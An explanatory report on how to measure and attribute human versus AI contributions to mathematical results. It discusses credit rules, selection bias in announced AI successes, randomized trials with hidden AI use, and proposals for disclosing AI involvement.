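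*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines a contributor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1. Those six degrees sum to 6 rather than 1, so they are not shares either.

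They can also depend on people who had no part in the result. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. If an AI system finds a proof just before a rival team would have found it independently, the system's responsibility is also 1/2. It would have been 1 if the rivals had worked on a different problem, and readers of the proof may never learn that the rivals existed.

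Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility assumes that all the relevant facts are known. When they are not, Chockler and Halpern use a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over what might have happened. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, though the one who fired the live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all. A reader could average over possible histories of a proof in the same way, but the result would describe the reader's uncertainty, not how the proof came about.

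Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, doubt that there is any overall degree of causal contribution. They imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Ranking them by ideas, hours or words gives a different answer to who contributed most. They adapt Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections to argue that no method of combining several such rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that a contributor who comes out ahead on every measure must come out ahead overall, and that no single measure always decides the result.

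Baron and colleagues do accept questions about how much of a divisible outcome somebody caused, such as how much pollution each of several people added to a lake. The number of problems solved is divisible in this way, unlike a theorem. It makes sense to say that an AI system raised the number of problems solved from 10 to 80 per hundred. It is much less clear what it would mean to say that the system did 56% of one proof, as a Shapley value of 45 out of 80 would suggest.

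### Counting steps and tokens

Tian and Narayanan argue that the human and AI shares of a proof can differ greatly depending on whether one measures time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance. The contributions may also depend on one another. A person's reduction of the problem might make an AI system's lemma possible, which might in turn make the rest of the person's proof possible.

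Dividing credit by token count is easy but particularly misleading. By this measure, Jarred Sumner's share of Anthropic's result on the zeta zeros is practically zero, even if Claude would have stopped early without him. A less efficient model that needed twice as many tokens to find the same proof would get a larger share.

The text of the proof may also provide few clues about who contributed what. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with papers that mathematicians had written about the same problems. The human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on a measure of how much a text explains its methods. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having resolved the problem. Ding cautions that all these texts record how people present research, which may differ from how they did it.

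### Subtracting what AI could have done

Guo would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, which avoids having to find out who did what. In our example, the mathematician and the AI system solve 80% of the problems together and the system solves 20% alone, so she gets credit for 80 − 20 = 60 points. If a better model solves 70% alone and 85% with her help, her credit falls to 15 points, even though she is as good as she was before, and it falls to zero once the model alone can match the pair.

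There are still good reasons for the rule. Guo argues that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the prose, so evaluators should hold every paper to the same baseline. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding AI use, because they would lose the same credit either way. The rule also suits some practical decisions. A department that already has the AI system should decide whether to hire the mathematician based on the 60 points she would add, not her Shapley value of 35, and a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the AI system should consider the 70 points it would add.

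Doron-Arad and Mossel prove in their main theorem that if credits must add up to the full value of a result and overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit, then credit can't depend on ways in which people could have obtained the result but didn't. Guo's rule does depend on what an AI system could have done, so it has to break one of these conditions. It breaks the first, because nobody receives the part of the value that Guo subtracts.

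But Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that rules which ignore the alternatives can reward people for worse work. Suppose a mathematician can publish an elegant proof worth 1 unit that rests entirely on someone else's contribution, or a clumsy proof of her own worth 0.1. A rule that meets both conditions, and gives nothing to people who add nothing, credits her with 0 for the elegant proof and 0.1 for the clumsy one, so she does better by publishing the clumsy one. Under Guo's rule, she would lose that advantage if standard tools could also produce the clumsy proof.

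Unreleased models are a harder problem for Guo. If OpenAI's staff prove a theorem with a model that nobody else has, standard tools can't reproduce the proof, so the rule would credit the model's work to the humans. Evaluators would also have to fix the baseline at a particular date so that people don't lose credit for old theorems.

The table shows how the rules treat our example.

| Rule | Mathematician | AI system | Total |
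|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Leave-one-out | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Guo's subtraction | 60 | Not assigned | 60 |

### Successes without failures

All four rules need success rates, and announcements are poor evidence of these because people rarely announce failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Suppose a company tries 300 open problems with an AI system that can solve only 1% of the problems it is given. The chance that the company has at least one success to announce is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

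Success rates have been low where researchers counted failures. In early 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of attempts at open problems posed by Paul Erdős, in which AI systems succeeded 1% to 2% of the time. Models have since improved a great deal. Adamczewski and Bloom later chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty and gave five newer models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none.

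Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, including one that Erdős had posed in 1931, but 172 attempts at 56 others all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000. If they had published only the five solutions, readers would not have known about the failures.

Selection can also make human help look less valuable than it is. Suppose people run the AI system from our example on 1,000 problems without help and solve 200, while mathematicians work with it on another 100 and solve 80. The mathematicians quadruple its success rate, from 20% to 80%. But they can't work on as many problems, so 71% of the 280 announced results come from the AI system alone, and a reader might conclude that the mathematicians hardly matter.

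Terence Tao finds that solutions to Erdős problems tend to be simpler when AI did more of the work, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He attributes this partly to selection, because people can run autonomous systems on large numbers of problems, including many easy ones that experts never got around to.

### Hints and rumors

The phrase "AI alone" can hide how much information a human supplied. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to attack a problem, only one works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 months on average, but someone who is told which one works needs only one month. That hint saves nine and a half months on average, though it may be a single sentence that appears nowhere in the proof.

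Hints can help even more when the search branches. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how fast the number of provable statements can grow. If you start with k statements and combine them in pairs at every step, you have roughly k² after one step, k⁴ after two and k⁸ after three. With k = 10, you have about 10⁸ after three steps and 10¹⁶ after four. A hint that removed the fourth step from a blind search would make the search a hundred million times smaller. Mathematicians and language models don't search blindly, so they would save less, but the example suggests why a good hint can matter more than a great deal of computing power.

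Just knowing that someone else has solved the problem can also help. Suppose a company values a proof at $50 million and thinks a $5 million attempt has a 1% chance of success. The attempt's expected value is $500,000, less than its cost, so the company doesn't try. Then it hears that a competitor has a proof and raises its estimate to 25%. The expected value is now $12.5 million, so it goes ahead. A false rumor can have the same effect, as OpenAI's decision to start on Navier–Stokes suggests.

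Some tests of AI systems supply this kind of information by design. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that uses problems mathematicians have solved but not published, all with short proofs. Anyone who knows how the problems were chosen therefore knows that a short proof exists. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Nobody had a guarantee that the 68 Erdős conjectures had short proofs, but the conjectures were probably also much harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores came from the information.

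If a hint raises the AI system's solo success rate from 20% to 60% and the paper doesn't mention it, readers will credit the system with all 60 percentage points. After publication, everyone has the hint, so if a model trained on the original paper proves the theorem again next year, that is little evidence that it could have proved it first.

### What a finished result can still establish

A replay test can show that some human input to a finished result was unnecessary, if the same system succeeds again without it. In Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. No mathematician guided these attempts, so neither result required expert guidance. People had still chosen the problems and checked that the formal statements matched them.

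A single success can be enough to show that expert steering was unnecessary for a result. Physics World reported that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and the model solved it. This one case doesn't show how often the model would solve similar problems.

Repeated runs provide some evidence about the success rate. If the six successful attempts had been independent and identical, they would rule out a success rate below about 61% with 95% confidence. Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budget and the setup, so this is only a rough guide. A single success would rule out only rates below 5% if it came from one attempt, and only a rate of zero if the number of attempts were unknown.

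Showing that an input was necessary is harder. GPT-6 Astra proved a third conjecture in only one of three attempts. A system with a one-in-three success rate will fail twice in a row 44% of the time, so two failures after someone removed a hint would be weak evidence that the system needed it.

None of these runs measures how often people would succeed without AI, which is also needed to calculate uplift. Sometimes an earlier paper shows that people could solve a problem without AI. The Decoder reports several cases in which an AI system "solved" a supposedly open problem and somebody then found a published solution. In those cases, the system can at most have saved someone a literature search or some work.

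A problem's age is weaker evidence than it seems that mathematicians would not have solved it soon without AI. Tao points out that many Erdős problems stayed open for decades because hardly anyone had tried them. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians had written numerous papers on the unit-distance problem and obtained partial results, so the failure of those mathematicians to settle it is much better evidence.

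## Which experiments measure uplift, and how does hidden AI use distort them?

A long record of failed attempts is only weak evidence of what people could have done without AI. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) measures this, as in the hypothetical trial that randomly assigned 200 experts to work with or without AI.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online trial of this kind with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied a report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. People in the AI group could chat with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among participants with less education and 0.83 among those with more.

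The researchers got these figures without working out which ideas in a reply were the participant's own. A trial can measure uplift even when nobody can tell, because it compares the average score of the AI group with that of similar people working without the assistant. Some people in the AI group may have copied everything and others may have asked a single question, but the average includes all of them.

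Researchers still need to know who used AI. Anyone in a control group who has a phone can ask a chatbot for help, and if they do, the experiment no longer compares people with AI to people without it.

### When the control group cheats

Contamination occurs when members of a control group use AI even though they were meant to work without it. Suppose using AI raises anyone's chance of solving a task by 20 percentage points. In the AI group, 90% of people use it, which raises the group's success rate by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. In the control group, 30% secretly use it, which raises that group's rate by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. The measured gap is 12 points, or 60% of the true effect.

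If the researchers know both usage rates, they can correct for this:

effect of using AI = gap in results / gap in usage rates

Here that gives 12 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 20 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. The "instrument" is the random assignment, which changes who uses AI but should have no other connection to the results.

Dropping the cheaters from the control group, as some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested, can bias the estimate. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* that comparing people by the treatment they actually received introduces selection bias. Suppose the 30% who cheat would have had a 20% chance of success unaided, and everyone else a 50% chance. If the AI group succeeds 59% of the time and the control group 47%, the gap is 12 points. Dropping the cheaters raises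 the control group's rate to 50% and shrinks the gap to 9 points, which makes the estimate worse. If the cheaters had been the strongest participants, dropping them would have made the gap too large.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. These admissions would be more useful for estimating the 30% than for deciding whom to exclude.

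The correction assumes that assignment affects the results only by changing who uses AI. If people in the control group are disappointed and try less hard, and this widens the gap by 3 points, the corrected estimate rises from 20 to 15 / 0.6 = 25 points, so the correction turns a 3-point error into a 5-point one. It also assumes that the hidden AI use is comparable to the use under study. A control participant who secretly consults a much stronger model than the one in the trial may gain more than 20 points.

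The corrected figure also describes only the participants whose AI use depends on their assigned group. If nobody uses AI only when told not to, these are 60% of participants in the example, while 30% would use it in either group and 10% in neither. Researchers who want a figure for everyone have to assume that AI would help the 10% as much as it helps the others, but these people may ignore it because it doesn't help them much. *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, a trial in Madagascar that made the same correction, states this assumption for women who did not sign up for the service.

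Medical researchers have some evidence that the method works. *Instrumental Variable Methods Reconcile Intention-to-Screen Effects Across Pragmatic Cancer Screening Trials* (Angrist and Hull, 2023) compared 17 sites in five bowel cancer screening trials. The raw effects and the share of people who followed their assignment both varied widely, but the corrected effects were very similar. Two AI trials with different raw results might likewise agree once researchers account for who used AI.

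### When nobody knows how many cheated

If we don't know what share of the control group used AI, the same 12-point gap is compatible with very different effects. The table assumes that 90% of the AI group used AI.

| Hidden use in the control group | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 points |
| 15% | 16 points |
| 30% | 20 points |
| 45% | 27 points |
| 60% | 40 points |

If hidden use reached 90%, both groups would use AI equally and the gap between them would disappear, however much AI helped. A reader who saw only "no difference between the groups" could not tell whether the AI system was useless or both groups had used it equally.

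Contamination also makes results noisier. A trial in which assignment changes usage by 60 percentage points needs about 2.8 times as many participants (1 / 0.6²) as one in which everyone complies. Knowing the 30% exactly would not remove the need for these extra participants.

Cruces and colleagues tried to detect hidden AI use. Their software saved each draft once a minute and recorded when participants left the page, which 31% of the control group did during the task. Among those who left, the researchers found direct signs of AI, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation, for a group equal to 6% of all control participants. For another 7%, word counts jumped as they did for people who used the assistant. In total, 13% of the control group were suspected of using AI, compared with 84% of the AI group who used the assistant.

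Dividing the raw effect by the 71-point difference multiplies it by about 1.4. Counting only the direct evidence would make the multiplier 1.3, and counting everyone who left the page would make it 1.9. The true multiplier could be even higher, because someone could read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in without leaving the page.

A rate of 13% would be normal in some areas of medicine. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that about one in eight control participants typically received the treatment. But researchers running those trials mostly had to worry about clinicians who treated both groups and about people talking to one another, whereas anyone in an AI study's control group could open an AI tool on their own.

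The uncorrected gap is still the right measure for some questions. If a company wants to know what happens when it offers people an assistant, it should include people who ignore the offer or already use something else. Cruces and colleagues report the effect of access for this reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the effect of access the main result and reporting the corrected effect as a check. Someone asking what people could do without AI needs the corrected figure.

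### Moving models and moving people

Besides hidden use, Paskov and colleagues heard about another difficulty in their July and August 2025 interviews, which is that the AI system can change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If every participant gets the update at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a product that changed partway through. The trial mixes two treatments if some participants have the new version while others still have the old one.

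Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. With so few users, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The participants' skill with AI varies too. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. Researchers may therefore learn little about next year's users from a trial with beginners, even if the model stays the same. A second trial with the same people would measure both what they had learned and any improvement in the model.

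The baseline also shifts as AI becomes part of ordinary software. If each new model adds 5 points over the tools people already have, four successive trials will each show an uplift of only 5 points, even though people now score 20 points higher than they did before the first model. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Participants usually know which group they are in, and nobody has devised a placebo for a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, hid the assignments from the investigators and analysts but could not hide them from the participants. People who expect AI to help may work harder when they have it. Whether researchers should remove this effect depends on what they want to measure, since people outside the trial also have expectations about AI.

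Published reports often omit the details readers need to judge these problems. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts to fill in the gaps, but only one of the 16 who agreed to talk worked at an AI company. The researchers attribute this mainly to limits on what company staff may disclose. So even the best account of how people run these trials contains little about trials run inside AI companies.

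*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for these problems. It recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout the study and reporting the version, settings and prompts. It also recommends tracking actual AI use with activity logs or screen recordings. The control group should have the same interface with the AI features turned off, so that the effects of the interface aren't attributed to the AI.

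The guidelines suggest randomizing whole teams where colleagues share their work, to limit spillover, in which people with AI pass its benefits to people without it. Otherwise, a mathematician in the control group could pick up an AI system's idea over lunch without breaking the rules. Randomizing teams makes the results less precise than randomizing individuals. If a tenth of the variation in results lies between teams, 200 people in teams of ten provide about as much information as 105 people working separately.

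The guidelines also set out four levels of transparency. Researchers reach the lowest by stating what they did, and the next by sharing their data, code and materials. At the third, an outsider confirms that the shared files are complete and that the code runs. The highest requires other people to repeat the analysis, try different analyses or run the study again with new participants. These demands are sensible but expensive for small teams, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines give better answers.

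### METR's developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced programmers. The second shows what can happen to such trials once people depend on AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had sixteen developers list tasks on large software projects they knew well, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They used early-2025 models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still a reason to be careful with any researcher's own estimate of how much AI helped.

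Becker and colleagues also checked the trial for hidden use by watching screen recordings. They found AI use in 3 of the 54 recordings they labeled from tasks where it was forbidden, or about 6%. Where AI was allowed, developers didn't prompt a model in about 16% of the labeled recordings. AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two conditions, rather than 100, and correcting for this raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to roughly 24%. Hidden use made the slowdown look smaller, so it can't explain why AI appeared to slow developers down.

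METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw figures, and calls the data unreliable.

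The main problem was that people didn't want to work without AI. More developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial can miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. Knowing who used AI would not reveal the saving, because the trial has no data on the other two tasks.

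Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of these. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, so enthusiasm for AI isn't the whole explanation.

Each possible fix has a drawback. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or having researchers choose the tasks. Developers couldn't hold back tasks that researchers chose, but those tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

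Mathematicians who rely on AI may be just as reluctant to give it up. A trial that recruited only mathematicians willing to work without AI for several months would miss the people whose results started the argument about uplift.

### What a clean trial misses

Even a trial with no cheating and no refusals is a poor way to study rare breakthroughs. Suppose a research team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a major theorem in a given year, and AI raises this to 5 in 1,000. A trial would need about 2,900 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. With 55 teams in each group, there is a 72% chance that no team succeeds, in which case the trial would show no uplift even though AI made success five times as likely.

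Experts are also scarce and expensive. One interviewee wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. For some open problems, only a few dozen people in the world may have the right background, and they talk to one another, so it would be hard to keep an AI-assisted group separate from a control group.

Long projects make the other difficulties worse, because the models have more time to change and the control group has more opportunities to cheat. Researchers mostly avoid this by using short tasks. Participants in Argentina took 21 minutes on average, and Becker and colleagues asked their developers to split larger tasks into pieces of two hours or less. But time saved on short tasks may not predict time saved on a long project. Someone who saves an hour on each piece might save much more over a year by learning on the first day that the whole approach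 won't work, or might save nothing because the project still has to wait for a committee that meets once a month.

A trial result doesn't show how the AI helped either. If mathematicians with AI prove more theorems, the system may have supplied ideas, caught errors or just spared them tedious calculations. Many decisions don't require knowing which, but it is very important for predicting whether the same system would help with a different kind of problem.

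### Adding an AI-only group and varying the human help

A trial with two groups can't show what the people in the AI group added. In the example with 200 experts, the uplift would be 70 points whether the AI system could solve 20% of the problems by itself or 80%. In the second case, the experts would have added nothing to the AI system's success rate. A third group, in which the AI system works alone, distinguishes the two cases.

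A group in which the AI works alone is cheap to add because nobody has to recruit or pay participants. But "alone" needs a strict definition, since a person who picks the best of ten attempts is also steering. Researchers should set the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them in advance, and grade the output by the same standard as every other group's. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent working alone could often write the core of the code their developers' projects needed, but left out documentation or tests. Whether that work counted as a success would have depended on how strict the grading was.

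Researchers could go further and vary how much human help the AI system gets. The numbers here are invented, but suppose they assign AI sessions at random to four conditions:

| Human help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Problem statement only | 20% |
| Encouragement to continue after giving up | 30% |
| Encouragement and one expert hint | 55% |
| Full collaboration with an expert | 80% |

Encouragement would add 10 points, the hint another 25, and everything else the expert does another 25. Results like these would help readers interpret a phrase such as "very little human input". They would also show whether remarks like Jarred Sumner's "keep going" usually change what Claude achieves.

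AI systems are more convenient subjects for this than mathematicians, because researchers can start a hundred sessions from the same point and send the encouragement to a random half of them. Choosing problems is harder, because nobody knows which hints are good for an open problem. The experiment therefore needs solved but unpublished problems, like those in First Proof, and a model that hasn't seen the solutions.

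Logged sessions can help explain how AI produces uplift. Cruces and colleagues found from chat logs that the assistant substantially helped participants with less education, while those with more education used it somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed prompts. They also asked everyone follow-up questions to answer without AI. People who had relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up if they had also worked hard on the task.

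These patterns are weaker evidence than the main result because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Hard-working people may do better on follow-up questions however they use the assistant. To test the mechanism properly, researchers could randomize the type of use, for example by letting one group ask AI only for ideas and another ask it only to check finished arguments.

When people refuse to give up AI, researchers can randomize access to a new tool instead. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages already. Suppose a company gives a random half of 2,000 mathematicians its next model six months early. Nobody loses a tool they already have, and six months is long enough for a real project. If 70% of the early group use the model and 10% of the others borrow a colleague's access, dividing the gap in results by 0.6,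 the difference in usage rates, corrects for the non-users and the borrowers. The result would be the new model's uplift over the tools mathematicians already use, not over working without AI.

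## What should researchers disclose and log so that contributions can be separated?

Researchers have to plan a trial before the work starts, but most AI-assisted theorems come from ordinary research that nobody set up as an experiment, so outsiders depend on what the people involved wrote down. Several groups have proposed rules for what to record, mostly to help readers assign credit or check a proof. Following those rules may not produce the information needed to estimate uplift, which includes how often people fail with the AI system, what they added to its successes, and some idea of how far they would have got without it.

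### What existing proposals cover

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that papers should include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", covering language models, proof assistants and other software. It leaves the exact form open because practice is still changing. An author could therefore comply by writing "We used Claude and Lean." Readers would know that the authors used AI, but not whether Claude found the proof or only formatted the bibliography.

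De Bie advises authors to name each model they used, say which section, theorem or lemma it helped with, and describe its role, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous because it can mean checking a proof for mathematical errors or checking its English. Authors should also declare funding from AI companies and early access to models.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. His own essay opens with a two-sentence statement listing the tasks he gave GPT-5.6 Sol, which included searching for legal precedents and supplying words he could define but not recall. That statement is more informative than many of the disclosures in mathematics papers.

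Tian and Narayanan propose that authors describe AI's part in four stages: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and articulating it for human readers. Each stage has its own grades. For example, a problem can be human-formulated, AI-refined or AI-originated, and a solution can come from direct prompting, a long collaboration or an automated search. When Tian and Narayanan graded published papers, they marked inferred grades with an asterisk to distinguish them from documented ones.

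This is a big improvement on a single label, but two very different papers can still get identical grades. Suppose one mathematician types a conjecture into a chatbot and gets a proof on the first try, while another tries 500 conjectures and gets one proof. Both used direct prompting on a human-formulated problem, and the four stages don't require the second mathematician to mention the other 499 conjectures.

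In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi proposes four levels of AI involvement, with stricter requirements for the top two. Authors at those levels would have to identify the AI system, its role, its known limitations and how people validated its work. Named people would also take responsibility for specific parts. This would be useful if a result turned out to be wrong. But validation happens after the system has produced its work, so authors could leave out a hint given beforehand.

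The most complete proposal is the checklist in *From Solvers to Research*. It has seven fields. One covers material human interventions, selections and corrections, and another, "outcome accounting", covers attempted targets and failed or excluded branches. Where legal and practical, researchers would also keep a "replay bundle" containing the exact prompts, raw outputs, tool results and unsuccessful branches.

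| Proposal | What the AI did | What people added | Failures | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Tools and computing resources | Not specified | Not specified | Sources of ideas, as far as authors can trace them |
| De Bie | Models, parts of the paper and roles | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Tian and Narayanan | Role at each of four stages | Roles and decisive contributions | Not specified | Earlier work and guidance that clarify the AI's task |
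| Caparelli Piochi | System, role and limitations | Validation and responsibility | Not specified | Not specified |
| *From Solvers to Research* | Models, prompts, tools and compute | Interventions, selections and corrections | Attempted targets and failed branches | Search for earlier results |

None of these would let an outsider calculate uplift, because none includes an estimate of what the same people would have done without AI. With the seven-field checklist, an outsider could calculate a success rate with AI and list the points where people steered. The others would mostly show an outsider what kind of AI use to ask about.

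In *A Modest Proposal*, the Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit suggests that mathematicians demand documentation from OpenAI of which agents and training data it used to solve Navier–Stokes, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. The dates would help with the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, though the training data would probably be much harder for OpenAI to document.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

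Many proposals summarize the human role with a numbered level of autonomy, but the same number means different things on different scales, so "a Level 4 result" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a level 4 system runs a whole research program within a broad field that people have chosen. In *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), level 4 means that an agent carries out a human's research plan while the human periodically reviews and redirects it. Caparelli Piochi's level 4 is independent research from start to finish. On the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed for Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, level 4 means a landmark breakthrough, not a degree of autonomy.

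One number is also too coarse for a project with several parts. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a mathematical model built with AI help and rates the AI's autonomy separately for each task. The AI was highly autonomous in running experiments and deploying the model, but people controlled the design of the model and its learning algorithm much more closely, so an average would describe neither kind of work accurately. The paper also notes that its levels measure autonomy and not productivity gains, so a project could rate highly on every task and still finish no sooner than it would have without AI.

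DeepMind's Human-AI Interaction Card is more useful because it lists what happened in order. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes a card covering ten research problems. It shows that a person pasted in the problems word for word, Aletheia responded, a person supplied a standard prompt for checking and formatting, and a second system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, responded. The card links to the raw prompts and outputs, so anyone can see that the people supplied no mathematics between the problem and the final text.

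A card like this works well for an exchange with four steps. But a card for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would have to summarize 2.7 million messages, and whoever wrote the summary would decide which human choices to include.

Even with a full transcript, people can disagree about what counts as autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who asks an AI system to clarify a technical point, and the system then makes its proof more rigorous. They think the proof could still count as autonomous if observers agree that the question contained no mathematical ideas, but they point out that only an expert would have known which point to ask about. Recording the question and who asked it is better than arguing about whether the proof was autonomous.

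### What First Proof learned

First Proof, the project that tests AI systems on solved but unpublished problems, began in February 2026 with almost no rules. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions in *First Proof* (2026), posted the answers in encrypted form, and invited everyone to try the questions for about a week. They suggested that participants share a complete transcript but didn't require one, and they did no formal grading.

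OpenAI and Google DeepMind both took part and reported similar headline results. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. A majority of the experts DeepMind consulted judged six of its proofs correct, though they disagreed about one of the six.

The human input behind these numbers differed greatly. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "limited human supervision", in which staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was also improving through training during this period, so a success after a suggestion might have come from the suggestion or from the extra training. OpenAI later published prompts that "aim to simulate" these interactions,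 which are less informative than a record of the interactions themselves.

DeepMind's staff didn't intervene while Aletheia worked, but they did choose between solutions from two versions of it. One version solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five. Experts picked a preferred solution for each problem, which brought the total to six. Their selection therefore added one or two solved problems, a substantial gain that can't be seen in the text of a proof.

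Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organizers of First Proof found it hard to tell how much of some entries the AI had produced on its own and how much came from mathematicians guiding it. For the second round, the organizers ran all the tests themselves. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they accepted only systems built on publicly available models, gave each system ten problems in a single file, and allowed no further contact for up to 24 hours. They then published the code, the logs, the referees' reports and the cost of each problem.

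Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one fixed prompt per problem cost $117 for all ten problems. A UCLA team's harness (a program that organizes many calls to a model) used the same underlying model and cost $4,799. Someone told only that "GPT-5.5 Pro" had solved a problem would not know whether it took a single prompt or the much more expensive harness.

In their fixed prompt, the organizers told the model to work very hard and to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". Jarred Sumner encouraged Claude in a similar way, but the organizers published their wording and used it on every problem.

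The logs also recorded causes of failure that had nothing to do with mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that solved six of the ten problems at about $350 each. It submitted nothing for problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's model kept timing out. From the scores alone, a reader could not tell this apart from a failure to find a proof.

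The organizers kept people out, so they measured what AI systems can do alone, but not what mathematicians can do with them. They did collect something close to a human baseline by having problem contributors describe the difficulty in advance. One pair had needed several days for their problem, while another had worked on theirs for four to five months.

These estimates are rough. A referee thought an expert who knew certain papers could have solved the several-day problem in a few hours. For problem 2, Richard Schwartz of Brown University expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to a related conjecture could finish fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the AI systems solved the problem by adapting his published proof. They look much faster than a student who had never seen that proof, but a student who had read it might have been almost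 as quick.

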